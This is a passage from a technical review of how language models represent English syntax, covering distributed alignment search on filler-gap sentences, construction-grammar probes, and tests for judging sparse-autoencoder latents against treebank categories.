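   b′ = b + (s·a − b·a) a

This gives b the source's value along a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. For example, if b is (1, 2), s is (4, 6) and a is (1, 0), then b′ is (4, 2).
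3. Let the model continue from b′. If the base is "I know that the man liked" and the source is "I know who the man liked", the edit should make a full stop more likely and "him" less likely.
4. Adjust a to make the source's next word more likely, and repeat with other pairs. The language model's weights stay the same.

Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction for each layer and each position from the filler onwards. They measured its effect on new sentences by

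ODDS = ln [ P(y_b)/P(y_s) × P′(y_s)/P′(y_b) ]

Here y_b and y_s are the words that should follow the base and the source, P is a word's probability after the unedited base, and P′ is its probability after the edit. If "him" is four times as likely as a full stop before the edit, and a full stop is four times as likely as "him" after it, the score is ln(4 × 4), or about 2.8. A score of zero means the edit had no effect. For each position, the layer used was the one with the highest average score.

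### Transfer to a new sentence type

In their main experiment, Boguraev and colleagues learned each direction from all the sentence types but one, then tested it on the type they had left out. They also varied whether the filler was animate, as in "who the man liked", or inanimate, as in "what the man built". The coefficients of their regression yield these fitted scores:

| Test sentences | At the filler | At "the" | At "man" | At the verb |
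|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type used in training, same animacy | 4.04 | 3.97 | 2.99 | 11.55 |
| New type, same animacy | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 10.83 |
| Type used in training, different animacy | 1.16 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 7.09 |
| New type, different animacy | 0.54 | 1.83 | 0.95 | 6.77 |

A direction applied to a new sentence type loses about half its effect at the filler but only 6% at the verb, where the difference between old and new types is not statistically significant. The model thus seems to represent the types partly differently at first and more similarly by the verb, where it has to predict whether an object follows.

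The directions had significantly less effect on both controls at every position. The control with "ran" and "liked" matters more, because a direction that encoded only that no object follows, or that only predicted a full stop, should have worked there too.

### Frequent types as sources

Boguraev and colleagues next trained directions on one sentence type at a time and tested each direction on all the other types. They treated the results as a network, with an arrow from one type to another wherever transfer exceeded a threshold, and counted the arrows at many thresholds. Types with many outgoing arrows are sources, and types with many incoming arrows are recipients.

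Rare sentence types tended to be recipients, and frequent types tended, less strongly, to be sources. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model encounters pseudo-clefts, for example, too rarely to develop a separate mechanism for them, so it uses the mechanism for similar but more common sentences.

Topicalisation and relative clauses were exceptions. Topicalisation is rare but received little transfer from other types, and relative clauses are the most frequent type but transferred little to others. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to a lack of similarity. They compared the types on four properties: the kind of filler, whether the subject and auxiliary swap places, what the clause is embedded under, and whether the filler is at the front by necessity or for emphasis. Transfer was stronger between types that matched, and what the clause is embedded under mattered at every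 position. Topicalisation and relative clauses share few of these properties with the types that might have transferred to or from them.

This explanation is plausible but depends on how they classified the fillers. They describe topicalisation as the only type whose filler is a phrase, because they treat the filler in a cleft as a silent element. But in their sentences, "the boy" appears in the same position in both topicalisation and clefts. The link with frequency is also based on only six counts, from a small treebank rather than Pythia's training text.

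### Animacy or vocabulary

The effect of animacy is surprising because standard accounts of filler-gap sentences don't include it. At the verb, animacy matters more than sentence type. Boguraev and colleagues compare the effect to the "lexical boost" in psychology, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if they also repeat the words.

But the inanimate sentences also have different verbs, such as "built" instead of "liked", and usually a different next word, such as "it" instead of "him", so the drop may be due to vocabulary rather than animacy. It may even come from the search, if that fitted the direction too closely to the words used in training.

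There is some evidence for this last possibility. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) used distributed alignment search on the same seven types in Pythia 1B, but tested the directions on sentences with entirely new vocabulary, where they did not generalise well. A usage-based linguist would expect a model's knowledge to be tied to particular words, but a badly fitted direction would give the same result even if the model's mechanism were general.

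Kumon and Yanaka's main method, activation patching, avoids this problem because it involves no training. It replaces the whole output of one component with that component's output for the other sentence in the pair. Its results were consistent between familiar and new vocabulary. The same three attention heads, in the eighth and tenth layers, carried information from the filler to the verb in all seven types. These heads also had high scores in 20 embedded questions from real text, and Gemma 3 models had a similar shared mechanism.

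The method does not always find a shared mechanism. Kumon and Yanaka also tested "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negative ("No student has liked any") or a condition ("if the guest eats any"). They found no single mechanism shared across eight such contexts.

When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the output of the three attention heads, Pythia generally got better at preferring grammatical filler-gap sentences to ungrammatical ones, but it also improved on agreement across an intervening phrase and several other tasks. The heads may therefore track sentence structure in general, not just connect fillers to gaps, in which case they are not evidence for a category of filler-gap sentences in particular. They might also carry different information for each type of filler-gap sentence. Distributed alignment search helps here because it tests whether the same direction works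 across types.

### Models trained on a child's share of text

Pythia was trained on far more language than a child encounters, so Desai and Nair applied distributed alignment search to a small model trained on the BabyLM corpus. This corpus has about 100 million words, roughly as many as an English-speaking child encounters by the age of 12, and includes conversation, children's television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles.

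They compared direct questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalisation, which is almost absent from it. The scores were about 0.8 after one million words of training and 3 after ten million, and effects above 8 began to appear only after about 50 million. After 100 million words, the averages were:

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
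| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

On questions, a direction learned from topicalisation had 74% of the effect of one learned from questions. When a direction learned from questions was tested on topicalisation, it had 63% of the effect of one learned from topicalisation. So the model shares much, but not all, of its processing between the two types. Transfer was again stronger, by 0.67, when animacy matched.

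Desai and Nair predicted more transfer from the frequent type to the rare one but found the opposite. They suggest that the model sees enough questions to develop a representation specific to them, but too few cases of topicalisation to do the same, so it uses a more general representation there. This would also explain how the model could score 9.79 on a type it had hardly encountered. It is unclear whether the asymmetry lasts with further training, because they report in the text that it disappears but write in a figure caption that it persists.

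Children seem to be sensitive to filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months, long before they have heard ten million words. Desai and Nair conclude that human learners need biases specific to language. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that this model learns more slowly than children. As they acknowledge, children also learn from what they see and from other people. They also chose the search settings to suit the model after 100 million words, so the search may have underestimated what the model knew earlier.

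### One mechanism or a network

These results are hard to explain if the constructions are wholly separate. The same attention heads contribute in all seven types, and a direction learned from the other types works almost as well on a new one. Generative syntax predicts this kind of sharing, but UD's labels do not reflect it.

A fully general mechanism should also work across clause boundaries. Boguraev and colleagues took directions learned from sentences with one clause and tested them on longer ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions transferred well up to "nurse", before anything in the sentence signals a second clause. Transfer fell at "said" and was clearly above chance again at "liked". Boguraev and colleagues attribute the fall to the verb, since the shorter sentences contain none like "said". If so, the mechanism is less general than a rule that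 ignores particular words, although the search is sensitive to vocabulary, which could produce the same drop.

The evidence on frequency is mixed. Kumon and Yanaka followed Pythia 1B through training and found that scores for embedded questions were close to their final level after 4,000 steps, while scores for the much rarer pseudo-clefts were still below theirs after 10,000. Both types eventually used the same mechanism. Usage-based linguists expect frequent patterns to be learned earlier, but a learner with one general rule might also need time to discover that a rare pattern follows it. A lasting effect of frequency in fully trained models would be stronger evidence. The pattern of sources and recipients is such an effect, but it has two exceptions, and the model trained on child-scale text showed the reverse.

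A network of related constructions fits the results best, since it predicts both a common core and differences between types. But this account is also flexible enough to have fit more sharing or less. A stricter test would be to retrain a model on text without clefts, as Misra and Mahowald did with another rare construction. If the mechanism is general, the model should handle clefts about equally well whichever other filler-gap sentences remain. If it is a network, the model should handle clefts worse after losing the types most similar to them than after losing the same number of less similar sentences.

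### What a sparse dictionary might miss

None of these three studies used a sparse autoencoder, so absorption or a badly chosen dictionary size cannot have affected their results. But distributed alignment search can find only the contrast the researcher supplies, here between sentences with and without a filler. If the model also grouped these sentences by whether they ask for information, the search would not reveal it. The learned direction could also change the output by a route the model does not normally use, as in the case from Makelov and colleagues. The low score after one million words of training shows that the search cannot produce a large effect in every network, but it does not rule out such a route.

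A sparse dictionary might reveal groupings that no researcher had thought to test, but it could also hide the shared mechanism. Suppose the activation at the verb combines a component shared by all filler-gap sentences with another specific to the sentence type. As with absorption, training for sparsity favours one latent per type that contains both components, even if the model uses the shared component in every type. A researcher who judged by where these latents fire would conclude that the model treats each construction separately. Comparing the latents with the direction a from distributed alignment search could correct the mistake. If a captures the shared component, the latents for all seven types should project onto it with the same sign.

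## Constructions that treebanks do not label

UD has no single label for filler-gap sentences, but every grammar of English has to explain them. English also has many smaller patterns with their own form and meaning, which construction grammarians count as part of grammar too. A latent that fired on one of these patterns would have no UD label to match, and the mismatch would come from an omission in the annotation. But a researcher who is free to add constructions can also add some that do not exist.

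### Three English constructions

The comparative correlative, as in "the more, the merrier" or "the faster you run, the sooner you tire", has two parts that each begin with "the" and a comparative. It means that one thing changes along with another. Words such as "the faster" don't have this meaning in other patterns, such as "the faster runner".

The noun-preposition-noun construction, as in "day after day", repeats a noun on either side of a preposition. The nouns usually have no determiner, although "day" normally needs one. The construction can express succession ("day after day"), contact ("chest to chest") or an exact match ("word for word").

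In the causal excess construction, as in "it was so big that it fell over", having too much of some quality has a result. Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right*, compared it with two other kinds of sentence that look the same:

| Sentence | Cause and effect | Without "so" |
|---|---|---|
| It was so big that it fell over | its size caused the fall | ungrammatical |
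| I was so happy that I was freed | being freed caused the happiness | grammatical |
| I was so certain that I saw you | none | grammatical |

"Happy" can appear in both causal types. In "I was so happy that I cried", the happiness caused the crying, while in "I was happy that I cried", the crying caused the happiness.

### What the UD tree leaves out

Zhou and colleagues collected their sentences from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews, which a program had parsed into UD trees. In all three types, the verb of the "that" clause attaches to the adjective as a clausal complement (ccomp), so "fell" has the same relation to "big" as "saw" has to "certain". The tree does not record that the clause after "big" depends on "so", or which event caused which. A latent that fired only on causal excess would have perfect precision for ccomp but very low recall, so it would look like one small part of a split.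 Human annotators might have distinguished some cases that the program did not.

UD treebanks are also inconsistent about "day after day". Some label it as a fixed expression, while others treat the second noun as an ordinary modifier of the first, like "Paris" in "the man from Paris".

### Adding construction labels to UD

*UCxn* (Weissweiler, Böbel and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a layer of construction labels to UD without changing the existing labels. Croft and Joakim Nivre, one of UD's main developers, are among the coauthors. A UD file has one line per word and ten columns, the last of which is free for extra information. UCxn puts the construction's name in that column, on the line of the construction's highest word in the tree. In "You have a pencil?", for example, "have" receives the label Interrogative-Polar-Direct.

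Weissweiler and colleagues wrote search patterns to find five families of constructions in treebanks for ten languages. They defined four of these by function: questions, conditionals, statements of existence ("There are yaks in Tibet") and resultatives ("They painted the door red"). This choice follows Haspelmath's principle that comparing languages requires concepts made for that purpose. They defined the fifth, noun-preposition-noun, by its form.

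The fifth construction was the easiest to find, because almost the same search works in every language. It is rare, with 33 examples in about 441,000 tokens across two English treebanks. Constructions defined by their function were harder to find, because UD mainly records form. "I hammered the metal flat" and "I left the door open" have the same UD structure, although only the first describes a change in the object's state. Weissweiler and colleagues also concluded that UD-based searches may not retrieve conditionals accurately.

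Labels from such searches can therefore inherit UD's limitations. A latent that fired on resultatives but not on sentences like "I left the door open" could be correct even if it didn't match the search's labels. UCxn's five families also leave out the comparative correlative and causal excess, so a latent for either would still have no matching label.

### Predicting a hidden word

Language models can be sensitive to these constructions whether or not a treebank labels them. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, tested this with RoBERTa, a model from 2019 that predicts hidden words, as BERT does. They used two measures. Global affinity is the probability that RoBERTa gives to the original word when that word is hidden. Local affinity measures how much the prediction for word i depends on word j:

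a(i, j) = JSD(P with i hidden, P with i and j hidden)

P is the list of probabilities for position i. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero if the two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. In "day after day", hiding the first "day" should greatly change the prediction for the second.

| Construction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal excess | Separate it from its look-alikes by the global affinity of "so" | 272 of 277 sentences correct |
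| Causal excess with several "that" clauses | Find the "that" with the highest local affinity to "so" | the right one in all 31 sentences |
| Comparative correlative | Hide the comparative and list the likeliest words, up to 98% of the probability | at least 99% of the listed words are comparatives in 98 of 99 cases |
| Noun-preposition-noun | Hide each noun in 162 acceptable sentences | high affinity with "upon" and "after", lower with "by" and "to" |

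The causal excess test works because the construction requires "so", whereas "very" could replace "so" in "I was so happy that I was freed". The test needs no trained classifier. The second test uses sentences like "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom", where "so" belongs with the second "that".

The figure of 272 is slightly generous. Rozner and colleagues examined the 11 sentences that at first seemed to be on the wrong side of the threshold, and decided that three had the wrong label and three were unclear or invalid. Some of these decisions are convincing, but nobody reviewed the sentences where RoBERTa's results matched the labels, so the corrections could only raise the score. Even with the original labels, RoBERTa was correct on 266 of the 277 sentences, or 96%, compared with about 66% for calling every sentence causal excess.

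Their evidence that RoBERTa distinguishes "so happy that I was freed" from "so certain that I saw you" is much weaker. They used 40 sentences to choose, from 49 affinities, the five that differed most between the two types, then showed on a map that these five separated the same 40 sentences. Choosing measures this way can produce some separation even in random data.

The noun-preposition-noun test used 100 randomly chosen nouns in sentences written by GPT-4, so RoBERTa's training data probably contained few of the combinations. The model did not always predict the repeated noun. In a sentence with "automation after automation", it gave the second "automation" a probability of only 1.7% and ranked dates such as 1945 higher.

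Rozner and colleagues do not regard affinity as a way of detecting constructions. "Hardware" and "hammer" have a high affinity in a sentence about shopping, though no construction connects them. The band name "Green Day" does form a unit, but RoBERTa gives it a low probability unless a word like "band" appears nearby. If "concert" appears as well, hiding either word makes little difference because the other is enough. Rozner and colleagues also treat RoBERTa as a summary of the text it learned from and do not examine its activations. Their results therefore show that text contains the information needed to distinguish these constructions, but not that any model has a feature for one.

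### What models infer from "so … that"

Zhou and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion a year earlier. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether a sentence implies the same sentence without "so". "I was so happy that I was freed" implies "I was happy that I was freed", but "I was so happy that I cried" does not imply "I was happy that I cried". The models were right on about 90% of the sentences where the answer was yes, but on fewer than 10% of the causal excess sentences, such as the second example. They strongly tended to answer yes, so even their correct answers are poor evidence of understanding.

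Zhou and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' activations, using different adjectives in the training and test sentences. Classifiers trained on whole-sentence activations from Llama 2 distinguished causal excess from each of the other types with 86.5% accuracy, so Llama 2 represented some of the difference even though its answers did not reflect it. Rozner and colleagues got better results from an older model by a more direct method, so the earlier failure probably had more to do with drawing inferences than with recognising the pattern.

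Later work on other constructions also found the difficulty with inference. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial, 2025) tested eight constructions, including the comparative correlative but not causal excess. One test has ordinary examples, such as "She hammered the metal flat". The other adds look-alikes, such as "A famous emperor buried scholars alive", where the burying did not make the scholars alive.

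| Model | Ordinary examples | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 64% |
| GPT-4o, with three examples in the prompt | 91% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 33% (chance) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after extra training | 66% | 39% |
| Mistral 8B | 49% | 36% |
| Mistral 8B, after extra training | 63% | 37% |
| People (from an earlier study) | 90% | 83% |

The extra training covered the eight constructions but not their look-alikes, so it rewarded models for interpreting every sentence of the form "she hammered the metal flat" as a resultative. This may explain the small gains on look-alikes, which Mackintosh and colleagues see as a sign that the models rely on surface cues. The training sentences also came from templates, and many questions were easy to answer by comparing single words. All of these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

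### Probes for "room to room"

Studies of activations are more relevant to the question of latents. Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, trained probes on BERT's activation at "to" in phrases like "day to day". The probes had to distinguish the construction from look-alikes such as "sticking plastic to plastic", where "plastic" is the object of the verb and "to plastic" completes its meaning. No noun appeared in both the training and the test data. Accuracy was above 90% by the fifth layer, compared with about 68% for a probe that used context-free vectors for the nouns.

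Scivetti and Schneider then changed the word order without retraining the probes, for example from "Go room to room" to "Go to room room". Probes on the first three layers often still classified such phrases as the construction. Probes on later layers mostly did not, with the best results at the ninth layer. The later probes therefore use more than the presence of particular words. However, "to room room" is ungrammatical, so a probe might exclude it because the activation is unusual, not because the construction is absent.

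Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026) raise another problem in *'Layer su Layer'*: the English look-alikes have a different sentence structure, so a probe could rule out "sticking plastic to plastic" from its structure alone. For their Italian study, they added look-alikes that are closer to the construction, such as *da agenzia ad agenzia* ("from agency to agency"). Probes on four models similar to BERT still performed well, but they beat context-free word vectors only in the middle and later layers.

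### Confirming a construction that does not exist

All these studies start from a construction that linguists already accept. If the model distinguishes it, the researcher concludes that the model has learned it, and otherwise that the model has failed. Dunn and Eida (2025) point out in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* that neither result could show that the construction doesn't exist. They tested what happens when a hypothesized construction isn't real.

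They took 100 sentences for each of five basic clause types, including passives and sentences with two objects, from English UD treebanks. All the sentences of one type are examples of the same construction, so any further division should be spurious. In the first experiment, they invented names such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction". They gave GPT-4 a name, an example and six more sentences of the same type, and asked it to pick the three that belonged to the construction. GPT-4 nearly always did so, and its groupings were between 90% and 95% consistent, whatever the name.

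These percentages need a comparison with random sorting. If each prompt used a fresh draw of six sentences from the 100, any two sentences would appear together about 0.3 times on average in 100 prompts. Most pairs that appeared together at all would do so only once, and a pair sorted only once cannot be sorted inconsistently. The consistency may therefore be less impressive than it looks, unless the calculation left such pairs out.

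The second experiment used activations from Pythia-1.4B, averaged over each sentence. A clustering program divided the 100 sentences of each type into two groups, except for the passives, which formed only one group in the unmodified activations. Dunn and Eida then trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. Its F1 was between 0.93 and 0.99, higher than the 0.79 to 0.93 for the five real clause types. But the groups had no apparent linguistic meaning, and the program put "He bought a gatehouse" and "He bought a postcard" in different ones.

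Dunn and Eida conclude that the model has learned constructions unknown to humans, but their method doesn't establish this. The program, k-means, assigns an activation z to the group whose centre, c₁ or c₂, is nearer. It belongs to the first group if

‖z − c₁‖² < ‖z − c₂‖²

which is equivalent to

2z·(c₁ − c₂) > ‖c₁‖² − ‖c₂‖²

This is a flat boundary, the kind their classifier can learn. A high score is therefore likely whenever the sentences differ broadly, such as in topic or style, even if the model has no construction corresponding to either group. Dunn and Eida tried to remove vocabulary's influence by subtracting the activation of a shuffled copy of each sentence, and they report that sentence length alone does not explain the groups, but other differences could remain.

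Their warning is still sound, because a high score would have convinced a researcher who had proposed one of these divisions as a grammatical hypothesis. The risk is greater with a large dictionary, where the researcher can search for a latent that fits. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire at random on five of ten test sentences. There are 252 ways to choose five sentences from ten, so on average about four latents will fire on exactly the five sentences in any given group. A researcher should therefore select latents on one set of sentences and score them on another. Running the same search on arbitrary divisions of a single construction would also show how good a match can arise by chance.

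### Control sentences for a construction latent

No published study appears to report a sparse latent that responds to a whole construction and not just to its words. The nearest work covers word classes (Bondielli and colleagues), number (Solinsky and Pakhomov) and pairings of a word with a position (Zhang and McCoy). *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes searching a dictionary for a broader range of linguistic properties, from phonetics to pragmatics. A latent that fires on "so big that it fell over" might also fire on "because", in which case it would represent the meaning of cause and effect and not a construction.

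Rarity alone does not explain the absence of such latents. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 250 million tokens, which would contain about 19,000 examples like "day after day" at the rate found in the two English treebanks. A latent for the construction could form if it lowered the training loss.

To identify one, a researcher would need two kinds of control: the same words in another pattern, and the same pattern with other words.

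| Construction | Same words, another pattern | Same pattern, other words |
|---|---|---|
| It rained day after day. | It rained the day after that day. | They built tower upon tower. |
| The bigger the boat, the slower the trip. | The bigger boat made the slower trip. | The more you read, the faster you learn. |
| It was so heavy that it sank. | It was that heavy, so it sank. | She was so tired that she slept. |

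A latent for "day" would fire on the first two sentences in the top row, while a latent for the construction would fire on the first and third. If a latent fired only on the first, it might represent "day after day" as a stored phrase, which usage-based linguists would expect alongside the general pattern. The control with "that day" also repeats the noun, so a latent that only detected repetition would fire on it too. The controls are all grammatical, unlike "to room room".

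In the bottom row, the heaviness causes the sinking in the first two sentences. A latent that fired on both, and also on "She was so tired that she slept", would probably represent a result, however the sentence expressed it. The opposite control is "I was so happy that I was freed", which has the same "so ... that" form but a different meaning. A latent for causal excess should fire on neither control. Comparing the second control with "I was so happy that I cried", which has the same adjective, would also rule out a latent that only responded to certain adjectives.

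The search results also depend on the word at which the latents are read. A left-to-right model cannot recognise "day after day" before the second "day", or tell "so happy that I cried" from "so happy that I was freed" until the clause after "that" is under way. A search limited to the activation at "so" would therefore miss a latent for causal excess even if the dictionary had one. Absorption could also hide a latent. If "day after day" is frequent enough to have its own latent, the latent for the general pattern may stay off there and fire only on less familiar phrases such as "tower upon tower".

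## How to tell a faulty feature from a faulty category

A mismatch can come from the model, the dictionary, the measuring procedure, the annotation scheme or the theory behind that scheme. The six cases differ in which of these causes the researchers blamed and which they ruled out.

| Case | Mismatch | What the researchers blamed | What they excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial languages (Hindupur and colleagues) | cross-cuts: latents that fire across word classes | the dictionary | the scheme and the theory, because the classes are correct by design; the model, because its activations separate the classes |
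| Parts of speech (Bondielli and colleagues) | splits and mergers | varied vocabulary and words with two uses; for interjections, the scheme | simple memorising of words, though not knowledge of each word's usual class |
| Grammatical number (Solinsky and Pakhomov) | gap: hardly any latents for singular nouns | the scheme, which treats singular and plural as equals | latents that have no effect on the verb, but not the dictionary |
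| Dependency trees (Schwartz and colleagues) | reversed links | the scheme's choice of heads | real errors by the learner, for most of the disputed links; no dictionary was involved |
| Filler-gap sentences (Boguraev and colleagues) | gap: no common label | nothing, since they did not score against UD | a simple prediction that no object follows; no dictionary was involved |
| Unlabelled constructions (Weissweiler and colleagues) | gap: no label | the scheme | nothing yet, since they did not examine latents |

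Only the experiments with artificial languages isolate a single cause. Solinsky and Pakhomov make the strongest latent-based case against a UD label, but training for sparsity could have kept the singular from appearing in the latents even if their models represent it. No study has yet shown that a latent is right and the theory behind a treebank is wrong, because none has excluded the other four causes.

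### Specific latents and the size of the dictionary

Construction grammar predicts latents for particular words, phrases and slots. Training for sparsity tends to produce such latents in large dictionaries anyway, so finding them is weak evidence for the theory. By Bayes' rule, the odds on construction grammar (C) against sharp, general categories (S) change by the factor

P(specific latents | C) / P(specific latents | S)

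If the probability is 0.95 under C and 0.90 under S, the factor is 1.06, which hardly changes the odds.

The test is whether English produces more specific latents than a language with sharp categories would. One way to estimate this is to build a control text by randomly swapping words of the same class and similar meaning, such as "afraid" with "frightened" and "asleep" with "sleeping", wherever they occur. "Afraid" and "frightened" would no longer tend to occur in different positions, so the control text would contain "the afraid boy" about as often as the words' frequencies imply. A small language model trained on this text, and an autoencoder trained on its activations with the usual settings, would provide the baseline.

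Suppose a dictionary of 16,000 latents has 20 narrow adjective latents for real English and 18 for the control, while a dictionary of 131,000 has 90 for real English and 85 for the control. The rise from 20 to 90 is mostly an effect of dictionary size. Only the excess over the control, two latents in the smaller dictionary and five in the larger, could support construction grammar. A control that exchanged adjectives without regard to meaning would be simpler, but it would also break up pairs like "tall tree", so the excess might reflect meaning rather than grammar.

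Some narrow latents may also match subclasses that linguists already recognise. *Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that linguists often disagree about how fine word classes should be, and that children are sensitive to several subclasses of adjectives. A latent for one of these subclasses would be a reason to refine the labels, but not to give up word classes.

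Researchers met a similar problem when they trained programs to sort words into groups without labelled examples. A common score, many-to-one accuracy, gives each group the treebank label most frequent in it and measures the share of words labelled correctly. *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS Induction* (Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman, 2010) tested this score on the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, which has 45 labels. For one of the oldest programs, accuracy rose to almost 85% as the number of groups increased to 200. Accuracy would reach 100% if each occurrence of a word in the corpus had its own group.

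They recommend V-measure, which also penalises splits. With T for the labels, C for the groups and H for entropy (a measure of uncertainty), it combines

homogeneity: h = 1 − H(T|C)/H(T)

completeness: c = 1 − H(C|T)/H(C)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

If a program puts 1,000 nouns in one group and splits 1,000 determiners into two groups of 500, many-to-one accuracy is still 100%. Homogeneity is 1, but completeness is 0.67, so the V-measure is 0.8. To apply these measures to latents, a researcher would first have to assign each word to one latent, such as the one that fires most strongly on it.

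V-measure penalises needless splits, but it also penalises splits that correspond to real differences between words. The score is calculated as if the labels were correct, so it cannot show whether a mismatch comes from a faulty latent or a faulty category.

### Five tests

| Test | Result if the latent is at fault | Result if the category is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with other seeds, sizes and types of dictionary | the mismatch changes or disappears | the mismatch remains |
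| Rescore under a rival annotation scheme | the mismatch remains under both schemes | the mismatch disappears, if the fault is in the scheme |
| Intervene on the latent | the model's output does not depend on it, or depends on it only in unnatural conditions | the output changes for the words the latent groups together, whatever their labels |
| Compare the latent's strength with human ratings of typicality | strength follows word frequency | strength follows typicality even among equally frequent words |
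| Predict how new words behave | the label predicts as well as the latent | the latent predicts better |

No single result is decisive. Agreement between encoders built on different assumptions about shape, such as TopK and SpaDE, is better evidence than agreement between two seeds, but these encoders are all designed to favor sparsity. As with dependency trees, the rival scheme also needs independent support. Huddleston and Pullum's treatment of "after" has such support.

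The typicality test needs a correction for frequency. If r_AT is the correlation between activation and typicality, r_AF between activation and frequency, and r_TF between typicality and frequency, the correlation that remains after allowing for frequency is

r = (r_AT − r_AF r_TF) / √((1 − r_AF²)(1 − r_TF²))

With r_AT = 0.5, r_AF = 0.6 and r_TF = 0.7, controlling for frequency reduces the correlation between activation and typicality to only 0.14, so the apparently strong link would be mostly an effect of frequency. Even a link that survived this correction would need comparison with a sharp category such as odd numbers, because people rate some odd numbers as more typical than others.

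Treebank labels could provide a second measure of typicality. In *Bayesian Models of Syntactic Category Acquisition*, Frank (2013) notes that if people have graded categories, a treebank's labels are like a sample of their judgements. One annotator's choice of "adjective" for "worth" doesn't show how close the decision was. If 100 annotators labelled "worth" in the same sentence and 60 chose "adjective", a researcher could compare that proportion with the strength of the adjective latent.

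### Judging word classes without labels

The fifth test is based on how words behave, which a broad label such as "verb" can predict badly. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) used BERT to suggest replacements for words in a sentence. When "thought" was followed by a clause, BERT suggested "figured" and "knew", which also take clauses. "Eat" is also a verb, but substituting it would make the sentence ungrammatical or change its structure.

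Stella Frank, Sharon Goldwater and Frank Keller turned substitution into a score in 2009. As Christodoulopoulos and colleagues explain, the method collects all the words that occur between the same two neighbours. "Blue" and "red" might both occur in "the _ ball", for example. If s is such a set and c is a group of words found by a program, the score combines precision and recall over pairs of words:

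SP = Σₛ Σ_c |s ∩ c|(|s ∩ c| − 1) / Σ_c |c|(|c| − 1)

SR = Σₛ Σ_c |s ∩ c|(|s ∩ c| − 1) / Σₛ |s|(|s| − 1)

SF = 2 · SP · SR / (SP + SR)

SP falls when a group contains words that do not share a frame, and SR falls when a program separates words that do.

In an invented corpus, "happy", "tall" and "frightened" occur in "the _ boy", while "afraid" and "aware" occur in "is _ of". A program that puts all five words in one class of adjectives has an SP of 0.4 (8/20), an SR of 1 and an SF of 0.57. A program with a separate class for each frame scores 1 on all three. The score therefore favors theories such as Croft's, which tie categories to particular positions, even though it does not depend on treebank labels.

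Christodoulopoulos and colleagues found the same tendency in real text. A tagger trained on the treebank reproduced nearly 98% of its labels but scored only 7.53% on SF, less than the old program that had learned its groups without labels. They suggest that the treebank's classes are purely syntactic, whereas substitution also depends on meaning. All their scores were below 20%, which makes it hard to tell good classes from mediocre ones.

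*Bootstrapping Structure into Language* quotes a more basic objection to substitution that Noam Chomsky raised in 1955. No two words in a sample occur in exactly the same contexts, so requiring complete substitutability makes categories too narrow, but requiring only one shared context makes them too broad, since "red" and "tennis" can both stand in "the _ ball". Frank, Goldwater and Keller's score reduces the problem by counting pairs over many frames, but it doesn't settle how much two words' contexts must overlap for the words to belong to the same category. A latent should therefore have to predict a behaviour that the researcher chose in advance, on words that were not used to find the latent.

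### A test on one imagined latent

A latent might fire on "afraid", "asleep" and "awake" after forms of "be", but hardly ever on "happy" or "tall". If it had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.03 for UD's adjective label, it would look like one small part of a split adjective feature. But it might represent adjectives that cannot come before a noun, a group that UD does not label.

The test uses 40 rare adjectives, such as "aglow" and "ornate", that do not occur in the autoencoder's training text or in the sentences used to find the latent. The researcher has the model read each word w after "was" and records whether the latent fires. Separately, the researcher measures how readily the model puts the word before a noun:

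d(w) = ln P(w | "They looked at the") − ln P(w | "They said the room was")

The subtraction removes much of the effect of the word's overall frequency. Known adjectives determine the cut-off. If "happy" and "tall" score above −2 and "afraid" and "asleep" score below it, a new word that scores below −2 counts as one to which the model gives relatively low probability before nouns. The latent has to predict this from a sentence where the word follows "was", so it cannot succeed just by detecting the word's position in that sentence.

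Say the model avoids 10 of the 40 words before nouns. The results might be:

| Basis for the prediction | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|
| UD's label: all adjectives can precede a noun | 30 |
| Spelling: words beginning with "a" cannot | 33 |
| The latent: words on which it fires cannot | 36 |
| A dictionary's note "not before a noun" | 36 |

The latent classifies six more words correctly than UD's label does, but its lead over the spelling rule is not convincing. If the latent and the rule disagree about five words and the latent is right about four of them, coin flips would do at least as well 19% of the time. A convincing comparison with the rule would need a few hundred words, including many like "ornate", which has no prefix, and "aloof", which begins with "a" but can stand before a noun.

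Even a clear lead would not refute the theory behind UD. The dictionary's note predicts as well as the latent, so adding a grammatical feature for such adjectives to UD could account for the result. The scheme would have been too coarse, but its assumption that every word belongs to a class could still be true. There would be evidence for graded categories if the strength of the latent also predicted differences in d(w) among the words that the dictionary marks, after controlling for frequency.

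To complete the test, researchers would train a second dictionary and intervene on the latent. If the second dictionary lacks the latent, a probe on the activations could check whether the model still represents the distinction. If removing the latent at "aglow" in "The room was aglow" makes the model more likely to write "the aglow room" later in the text, the model uses the latent to restrict the word's position.

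### Starting from a linguist's list

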